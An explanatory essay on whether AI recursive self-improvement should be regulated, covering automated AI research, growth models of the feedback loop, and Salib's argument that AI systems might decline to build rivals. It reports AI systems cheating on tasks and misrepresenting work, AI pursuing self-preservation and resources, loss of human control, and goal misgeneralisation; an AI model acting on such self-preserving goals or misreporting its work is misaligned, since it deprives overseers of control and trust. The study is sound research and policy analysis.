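# Should the risk of AI self-improvement be regulated by default or given low priority?

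## What AI self-improvement is and what the two policy positions claim

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. It was a thought experiment for decades, but in about 2025 the companies that train the most capable AI models began delegating a growing share of their programming and research to those models. Some people now want governments to regulate automated AI research before anyone has shown that it does harm. Others think runaway self-improvement is too unlikely, too slow or too vaguely defined to warrant its own rules.

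Part of the disagreement arises because people use "self-improvement" both for a programmer accepting a line of code from a model and for a hypothetical machine that designs its successor without human involvement.

### Good's argument and the later term

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument about AI self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

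Good favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. But he added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A Gizmodo article restores this condition to the often-quoted passage.

The weak point in Good's argument is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, granted for the sake of argument that people can eventually build an artificial intellect equal to their own. That intellect could then build another of the same level, but it does not logically follow that either could improve without limit. Even if every machine can outdo its designer, the gains may shrink. Improvements of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, halving each time, never add up to more than 20. To rule this out, Good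 needs something like what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the return on reinvested thinking as an open quantitative problem, closer to economics than to logic.

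In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky originally expected an all-or-nothing outcome. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" once someone applies it to itself, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace. Current usage is wider. Ord applies the term to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes gains that quickly fizzle out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in its report *When AI builds itself* (2026) for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by Ord's definition but does not yet exist by Anthropic's.

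An intelligence explosion is a more specific idea, which in its modern form concerns speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper has more than twenty authors, including academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It concentrates on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. A company can use improved software for further research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

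### What AI now does in AI research

Researchers develop a new AI model through a cycle that repeats many times. They start with an idea, such as a different way of choosing training data, then turn it into code and test it on a small model, because testing it on a full-sized one would cost too much. Ideas that work go into a large training run, in which many chips adjust the model's internal numbers, sometimes for three months or longer. Researchers then evaluate what the finished model can do and how safely it behaves, and use the results to come up with new ideas.

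AI does more of the work in some parts of this cycle than in others, and it does the most in coding. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. It also says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people on well-specified experiments. Models also do some of the constant repair that training runs need. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, a job that would normally take two to three days. OpenAI reports that it uses agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) to help test and secure future models.

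Ideas are the part of AI research that still depends most on people. Anthropic's staff choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and the company acknowledges that Claude is far behind people in this kind of judgement. Anthropic is describing its own product, and outsiders can check few of its claims. Chan and colleagues find the overall trend convincing, but add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

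### Four degrees of self-improvement

AI self-improvement can be divided into four degrees according to which decisions people have stopped making. For policy, this matters more than how much of the work AI does.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people do | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting researchers | Answers questions, suggests pieces of code | Make every decision and run every step | Common since the chatbots of 2023 |
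| Completing tasks | Takes a specified job, such as fixing a bug or speeding up a program, and returns a result | Set the job and check the result | Routine at leading companies |
| Running projects | Takes a goal, designs the experiments, runs them, interprets them and tries again | Choose the problem and the measure of success | Shown on some problems; people often have to step in |
| Designing a successor without people | Sets the research agenda, then designs, trains and tests the next system | Nothing that the process depends on | No disclosed case |

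Anthropic compares the progression to a career. A new employee hears that the export button is broken and fixes it. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude reliably does the new employee's work and increasingly does the experienced employee's. In April 2026 Anthropic published an account of a project run by Claude agents, which worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

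In the most advanced form of self-improvement, an AI system would set its own research agenda or design its own successors. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that no disclosed system does either. The finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies choose what to publish.

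Self-improvement has begun in the sense that AI helps build the next AI, but AI does not build the next AI by itself. Evidence that AI helps, such as its 80% share of code, does not show that it works alone, because people could still be making every decision about what the code is for.

The line between running projects and designing a successor is also less clear than it looks in a table. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude produces code faster than people can read it. A company under pressure could respond by approving changes that nobody has understood. People would still formally approve the changes, but the AI would in effect be making the decisions. This is one reason legislators struggle to define self-improvement in law.

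### Why internal deployment matters

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, often before any public release. For most products, such as cars, testing before sale is early enough because they don't affect the public until people use them. An AI model that does research is different because it can start work on the next model as soon as the company finishes training it, without any customers or a public launch. Anthropic's chart of programmers' output marks the date when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release.

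Any self-improvement loop would therefore run before a product reaches the public, and could in principle complete more than one cycle between two releases. A rule that takes effect when a company puts a model on sale would cover the finished model but not the process that produced it. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside the company noticing.

Outsiders currently know little about AI self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues report that no systematic figures exist on how much research AI has taken over, how much compute (computing hardware and time) goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

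### The two positions, and one between them

Default regulation means legal duties that apply to automated AI research before anyone has shown harm. The developer must show that its research is safe enough to continue, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. The duties can be light or severe. Ord lists possible restrictions, whether in law or in company policy: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, forced pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches. Someone who wants only monitoring still favours default regulation if the duty applies now and to every developer within its scope.

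Deprioritisation means treating the risk as too improbable or too remote for dedicated rules now, and giving other issues political priority. Someone can hold this position while believing that AI already speeds up research and wanting strict laws on AI-enabled fraud or job losses. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a camp with one motive for this position, the fear that unrealistic worries will undermine the good that AI can do.

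The two positions reflect different habits of dealing with the unknown. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, says much depends on whether one's default is to hold back until people understand a new system better or to move forward and fix problems as they come up. Zittrain once named the second approach the "procrastination principle" and credits it with the open internet and Wikipedia, but he is much less sure of it for AI.

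A third option, between these two, is to prepare powers now and use them later. A legislature could pass a trigger rule, a duty that takes effect only when a stated indicator reaches a set level. Chan and colleagues favour this kind of preparation because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. They propose, among other things, that governments develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A trigger works only if someone can read the indicator, so in practice this option needs at least a reporting duty that applies from the start, which is a small amount of default regulation.

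### Four claims that need separate judgement

The case for acting on self-improvement usually arrives as one story. It contains four claims:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up feeds itself.
3. The result is dangerous.
4. Rules made now would help.

Hardly anyone who follows the field denies that AI speeds up some of the work of AI research, but how much it speeds up overall progress is less clear. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* ranks AI systems by how much they accelerate the labour that goes into AI research, and distinguishes this from the overall pace of AI progress. The two can differ widely, because a team that writes its code four times faster may still wait just as long for the chips to finish an experiment.

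It is harder to tell whether the speed-up feeds itself. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) used a bond to explain the difference between a one-time gain and compound growth. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it yields in interest each year. The bond raises his income only once. For compound growth, he must keep reinvesting the interest. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that optimises itself is like the single bond, since it gets faster only once. Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if Intel's engineers could only use computers from 1998. He guessed that the next doubling of chip density would take perhaps nineteen months instead of eighteen, which would mean that better chips do little to speed up chip design. A commenter replied that nobody could simulate modern chips on such old machines, but neither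 of them had Intel's figures. In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson objected more generally that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth ever accelerating.

The same test applies to AI companies. Taking their models away would slow them down, which supports the claim about speed. The claim about feedback also requires each better model to shorten the wait for the next one by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Chan and colleagues think this is possible, based on preliminary evidence, but that frictions such as limited compute and tasks that resist automation could prevent it. Someone who expects these frictions to prevent it can accept every figure about AI-written code without expecting an intelligence explosion.

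Fast self-improvement is not necessarily dangerous. I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion and wanted it to come early. Yudkowsky, who is known as far more pessimistic, wrote in his 2013 paper that a very fast takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. Chan and colleagues fear that society would have too little time to adapt, that people would lose control of AI systems, and that whoever held the most capable systems could escape the usual checks on power. They also say these harms might not occur, because AI could surpass people in narrow fields long before it does so generally, physical experiments and supply chains would still take time, and AI could also speed up safety research.

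People can accept that AI self-improvement is dangerous and still doubt that regulation would work well. CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Regulators may therefore target the wrong thing. Chan and colleagues want governments to act urgently, but they caution that a badly drafted power could let a government slow every company except one it favours, and that delay would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments.

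Doubt about each claim lowers the chance that all of them are true. To use invented numbers, someone might be certain that AI speeds up research and give each of the other three claims a 70% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true would then be about 34%. Whether that is high enough to justify legislation depends on how bad the outcome would be and how burdensome the rules would be, so two people could agree on all the percentages and still vote differently.

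Some rules would be worth having even if the speed-up in AI research never became self-reinforcing. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents already have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. This is a security problem at today's level of automation, so even a legislator who thinks an intelligence explosion is a fantasy has a reason to care about what happens inside AI companies.

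## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Better software gives an AI company more automated researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. In recent years, several groups have studied this question using an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 in a model of economic growth.

### The condition for acceleration

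Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of compute can achieve. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computing. Let L be the amount of research labour and g the rate at which A grows. The equation is:

g = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, it multiplies the pace by only about 1.41, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the pace a team of a given size can sustain.

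With human researchers, progress stays steady only if the team grows fast enough to make up for problems getting harder. This happens when λ times the growth rate of research labour, L, equals β times the growth rate of software efficiency, A. Software efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour, and this ratio is r, the returns to research effort. For example, if software efficiency doubles one and a half times while research labour doubles once, r is 1.5.

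Full automation changes where the labour comes from. Once AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and substituting A for L gives (with a new constant):

g = c · A^(λ−β)

The pace now rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, doubling the AI workforce produces less than one doubling of software, too little to keep up with the growing difficulty, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before.

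The difference λ − β determines how quickly the pace picks up. Since A grows at rate g, the pace g itself grows at rate (λ − β) · g. Solving this gives the time until progress is ten times as fast as at the start, where g0 is the starting pace:

time = 0.9 / ((λ − β) · g0)

If λ is 1 and r is 1.5, then β is 2/3 and λ − β is 1/3. If software efficiency is growing sixfold a year when full automation arrives, g0 is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. Software would then become a thousand times as efficient as at the start in 0.9 / (0.333 × 1.79), or about 1.5 years. Under the same equation, it would become infinitely efficient two months later, so the equation must stop being true before then.

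Chan and colleagues also arrive at about 1.5 years, with somewhat different inputs. In their supplementary material, they set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, equivalent to growth of a little over sixfold a year. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the previous one, and nine doublings take 17 months. By then, what is now a year of progress would take about five weeks. The continuous formula above gives 15 months for the same inputs because it has the pace rising during the first doubling too.

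The value of 1.40 for λ is oddly high, since economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. But lowering λ alone probably overcorrects, because steady past growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, with little information about either number alone. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 21 months instead of 15.

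### Estimates of r and why they are weak

The figures for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would put all three subfields above the threshold of 1. But the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so in the first two subfields the data are also compatible with a loop that fades.

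Research clearly has diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The value of r depends on whether AI software has had enough progress per added researcher to outweigh this, and the available data on both progress and added researchers are poor.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the labour input to research by counting the different people who have published papers in a field. The count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped if the field is defined too narrowly, and includes people who contributed nothing if it is defined too broadly. Either error distorts r unless the miscounted group grew at the same rate as the rest.

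The estimates measure research output by how much less compute a model needs for training. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the compute needed to *use* a model, and nobody knows whether research reduces the two at similar rates. Chan and colleagues have to assume that a more capable model counts as proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

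The largest problem is that compute grew quickly over the same years. Some of the best ideas in AI only work well with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If researchers had discovered it when compute was not growing, it would have looked like a minor improvement. Estimates of r from this period may therefore count gains that depended on more chips as software progress, in which case r would be lower in a software-only loop.

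Other omissions may cause the models to understate the feedback loop. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on specific skills and better tools. They also measure research labour only by quantity, although a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. If AI systems become better researchers as well as more numerous, the effective workforce grows faster than the equation assumes.

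Ho and Whitfill think the debate's data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and argue that experiments would help more than further analysis of old figures. Their central estimates are a reason to take acceleration seriously, but are too uncertain to support a forecast in months.

### Whether experiments need more chips

The calculation so far leaves out an advantage and an obstacle. The advantage is that full automation would enlarge the research workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would support the work of roughly 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need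 about as much compute to run as today's.

These 20 million researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people now use for experiments. If experiments limit the speed of research, most of them would be waiting for chips.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input, such as researchers' thinking time, can replace another, such as compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of compute by thinking longer, for example to design experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, thinking and compute are complements, and adding more of one soon becomes useless without more of the other.

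Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for explosive growth in each case when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be larger, and would have to exceed 2 if labour and compute had equal weight. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

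Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A heavy shift towards compute would suggest that compute and researchers can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analysed them in two ways.

The first version counted raw compute and gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

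The two versions disagree because calculations became cheaper, while models grew so quickly that the cost of a large experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. Companies appear to have bought more compute as it got cheaper if the analysis counts raw compute, but if it counts large experiments, they appear to have kept buying them as the price rose, as buyers do when they cannot manage without something.

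Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first uses better data, but adding the size of frontier models to the analysis reversed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version were right.

Both versions also depend on the bold assumption that research compute is one third of training compute for every company in every year. Companies don't publish their research compute, so the paper bases this share on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments. An error that stays the same over time would not bias the estimate of σ, but a changing share would. The first result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another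 way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

How much a shortage of compute slows AI research depends on how small an informative experiment can be. More efficient algorithms do not remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the full training run in the same proportion. The limit would ease if researchers learned to predict the behaviour of large models from ever smaller tests. They can already do this for some properties of a model, but the value of some improvements becomes clear only at full size.

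Even a real compute bottleneck might leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a case in which labour and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That rules out endless acceleration, but at that speed two and a half years of progress would take a month. Anyone who expects compute to prevent an intelligence explosion therefore has to argue that it would limit progress early and severely.

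Compute would also grow over time, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in an extended version of their model and expect it to run more slowly than the software loop.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In coding and mathematics, developers have partly got round this by letting models produce their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research because an AI agent can make a change, test it and see the result quickly. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

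This difference matters because a feedback loop needs only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. AI might quickly solve old problems in mathematics and optimise its own code, yet progress slowly at work where success is hard to check. Skills could also spill over from one kind of work to the other, for example if an AI system discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

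Humans may still do some of the tasks within AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple case to show why this can make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose that a system depends on two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, total compute use falls by half and then stops falling. A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

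*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, uses a more elaborate model in which several fields speed one another up. Better software helps hardware research, better hardware helps software research, and the resulting economic growth pays for more of both. The paper examines how many tasks AI would have to take over before these loops together produced explosive growth, which in the model means that research labour and economic output go to infinity in finite time.

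The thresholds are low. Clark reports in *Import AI 456* that automating 13% of tasks across all sectors would reach the threshold, as would automating 17% in software and hardware research alone, or 20% in hardware research alone. Hardware matters most because returns to research there are about five times those in software. Automating all of software research alone would only just reach the threshold, under assumptions that the paper calls fairly conservative. Clark, who works at Anthropic, adds that Korinek is now a colleague of his there.

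These percentages describe where the economy would eventually end up, and an explosion could come years after one is crossed. In one of the paper's simulations, AI automates all software research and 5% of everything else, and the explosion takes about six years to arrive.

The result for software alone is the most relevant to a loop inside an AI company. It corresponds to an r of about 1, at which progress neither accelerates nor fades. Chan and colleagues use estimates of r that average about 1.4 and get a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the gap between their results comes more from the choice of data and assumptions than from rival schools of thought.

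The 13% threshold shows that hard-to-automate tasks need not block an explosion if many fields automate at once. It doesn't show which tasks will be hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no empirical data on this.

### How long each cycle takes

The basic equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in software immediately produced better researchers, but AI development happens in rounds. At the end of the worked example above, software was growing at ten times its original pace. If all gains came from new three-month training runs, each run would have to produce a model about 88 times as efficient as the last to sustain that pace, compared with about 1.6 times at the starting pace.

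Companies can shorten the wait for better models by continuing to improve a model after its main training run and by using more efficient methods, which reach a given level of capability in less time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that such methods could make training runs and experiments progressively faster, allowing progress to keep accelerating. Nobody has direct evidence of how much time they can save.

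Ord's analysis centres on this waiting time, which he calls the generation time: the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. He shows that it separates two kinds of growth that the standard equation does not distinguish.

Suppose that AI starts at level 2 and that its rate of improvement is the square of its current level. If improvement is continuous, the level reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If it instead arrives in a lump at the end of each unit, the level goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, to 1,806 and to more than 3 million. This growth is far faster than exponential, but the level is finite after any number of rounds. If the time between improvements is fixed, no rule for their size can make the level infinite by a given date.

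Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and faster computers halve the time for each later one. The waits of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. The gain per round then hardly matters, since even a constant improvement each time would add up to infinity. Ord doubts that real research could go this way, because every loop he considers seems to have some minimum length.

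His analysis sorts feedback loops as follows.

| How the loop behaves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| Each round adds a smaller percentage than the last, and rounds stay the same length | It fizzles: growth continues for a while but at a falling rate |
| Each round adds the same percentage, and rounds stay the same length | It grows exponentially, at a faster rate than before if AI has made the rounds shorter |
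| Each round adds a larger percentage, but rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum | It grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite |
| Gains add up without limit, and rounds shrink towards zero fast enough | It becomes infinite by a fixed date in the model |

Ord finds it quite plausible that progress will start at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain, then speed up as AI takes over and rounds become shorter. When the rounds reach their minimum length, growth would settle at a much higher exponential rate, and it would later level off as AI approaches some ceiling. The ceiling could come from chips, training data, the type of algorithm or the growing complexity of the system, and it might be well below the limits of intelligence itself.

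This makes the most dramatic outcome less likely. It does little to address concerns about speed, though, because the middle of the sequence contains an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of years of progress within months. Ord himself gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and never accelerates it further. That would still produce a decade of progress every year.

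### How strong the feedback is now

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies after full automation, which has not happened. Cunningham and colleagues find that, on present figures, today's partial automation does not make progress self-sustaining, meaning that AI capabilities would not accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

They multiply three numbers:

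1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort rises.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, each gain in algorithms leads to a larger one on the next pass through the loop, even after allowing for problems getting harder. The first number is estimated at 1, assuming that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is estimated at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

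The second number is the least certain. To bring the product above 1, it has to exceed 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation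 that assesses risks from AI development, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

The threshold is uncertain too. The figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study of the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold progress a year across all stages. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But inputs have probably grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster input growth means each unit of research achieves less, which raises the threshold again.

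So the loop seems unlikely to be self-sustaining already. That would require the high estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's generous view of their own productivity to both be right, and inputs not to have accelerated much. But the average since early 2025 may hide a rising trend, because recent models have probably helped researchers more per point than older ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the second number to keep increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

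METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note on the paper by two of its authors, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. It lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but finds none of the evidence overwhelming.

### What the models can settle

The models are most useful for testing arguments that skip a step, because they show which number a claim depends on and its proponents must defend. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee an explosion, because r might be below 1 or experiments might need more chips. Progress could also be fast despite a compute bottleneck, if the limit lies far above today's pace.

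The models do not provide the numbers needed to use them. AI companies hold much of the missing information, such as how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues could find no figures for spending on running AI researchers. Until companies publish more, modellers will keep fitting equations to counts of published authors and estimates from job advertisements.

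Even with better measurements, applying the standard equation to an explosion would mean extrapolating far beyond past growth. Economists have tested the equation on industries that grew by a few percent a year, whereas in the worked example software becomes about fifteen times as efficient in the first year and improves much faster after that. The equation also converts an enormous workforce into enormous progress without accounting for problems that have to be solved in sequence. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or exclude an explosion, since growth that looks weak now could strengthen later, and growth that looks strong could weaken. If monthly growth in some measure of AI rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, the measure would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would not necessarily be heading for infinity.

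The choice of measure can also mislead. Ord discusses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon could in principle rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but the model might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas, which research requires.

Policymakers can also pay too much attention to whether r is above or below 1. Suppose that r is only 0.8, with λ at 1, so that the loop is certain to fade. Suppose also that full automation makes research ten times as fast on the day it arrives, because the workforce suddenly becomes much larger. The pace would start to fall immediately, and after a year it would be less than twice today's. But in that year software would advance as much as it would in almost four years at today's pace, with nearly half of the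 advance coming in the first three months.

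## Arguments that self-improvement will stall, matter less or be declined by AI systems

The equations for the feedback loop rest on the assumptions that AI systems will work on their successors once they can, that they can supply the ideas the research needs, and that faster progress inside a company soon matters outside it. Some sceptics accept these assumptions but dispute the numbers. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Others reject the assumptions, and their arguments would matter even if r were well above 1.

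### Whether an AI system would build its own rival

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that most capable AI systems would have good reason not to improve themselves, because a more capable successor threatens its maker in the same way that a more capable AI threatens people. Writers on AI risk have usually assumed that a capable system would improve itself as soon as it could, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, and claims only that a system that pursues goals would act as if it had such feelings.

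His premises come from the standard case for AI risk:

1. Ability and goals are independent, so a highly capable system could have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, a capable system has reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, which can bring it into conflict with others.
3. Alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard, and roughly as hard for an AI maker as for a human one.

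If these are true, a system that understands them and cannot align its successor would refrain from building one.

Premise 3 needs the most defence, because an AI system seems to have an advantage over people in specifying its successor's goals. Human goals are vague, but developers write an AI system's training goal as a formula that scores its behaviour, and the system could give its successor the same formula. Salib replies that the system may not care about the formula. If developers train an AI to make paper clips and it succeeds by bending wire, it may come to value bending. A successor trained on the same formula may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would score better on the formula, but it would compete for metal with the original system, which values bending.

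This kind of slippage, called goal misgeneralisation, has happened in experiments. In one that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, using one key for each. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then gave the system twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

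Salib also considers ways around the problem. A system could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal refers to itself (such as the metal that *this* system bends), each copy is a competitor. The system could instead run on faster hardware, which is less risky but might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Whether a system refrains from self-improvement then depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: improving AI, recognizing the risk in doing so, and aligning the resulting system. Salib considers all six possible orders.

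| Order of arrival | What the AI system does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without a pause | High | Low |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low | Low |
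| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High | Low |

He thinks AI systems will most probably see the risk first, become able to improve AI second and solve alignment last, because people usually solve easier problems before harder ones. Nearly everyone can follow the argument for AI risk, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems could influence it.

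A less obvious step in the table's last column is that if AI systems learned to align successors before they could improve AI, people would probably solve alignment soon too, because alignment would have to be the easier problem and people can already improve AI. Salib's argument is weaker for the orders in which alignment comes before any awareness of risk. Good behaviour would then have to emerge by itself as ability grows, perhaps because every sufficiently intelligent system recognises the same moral facts, and those facts would also have to suit humans.

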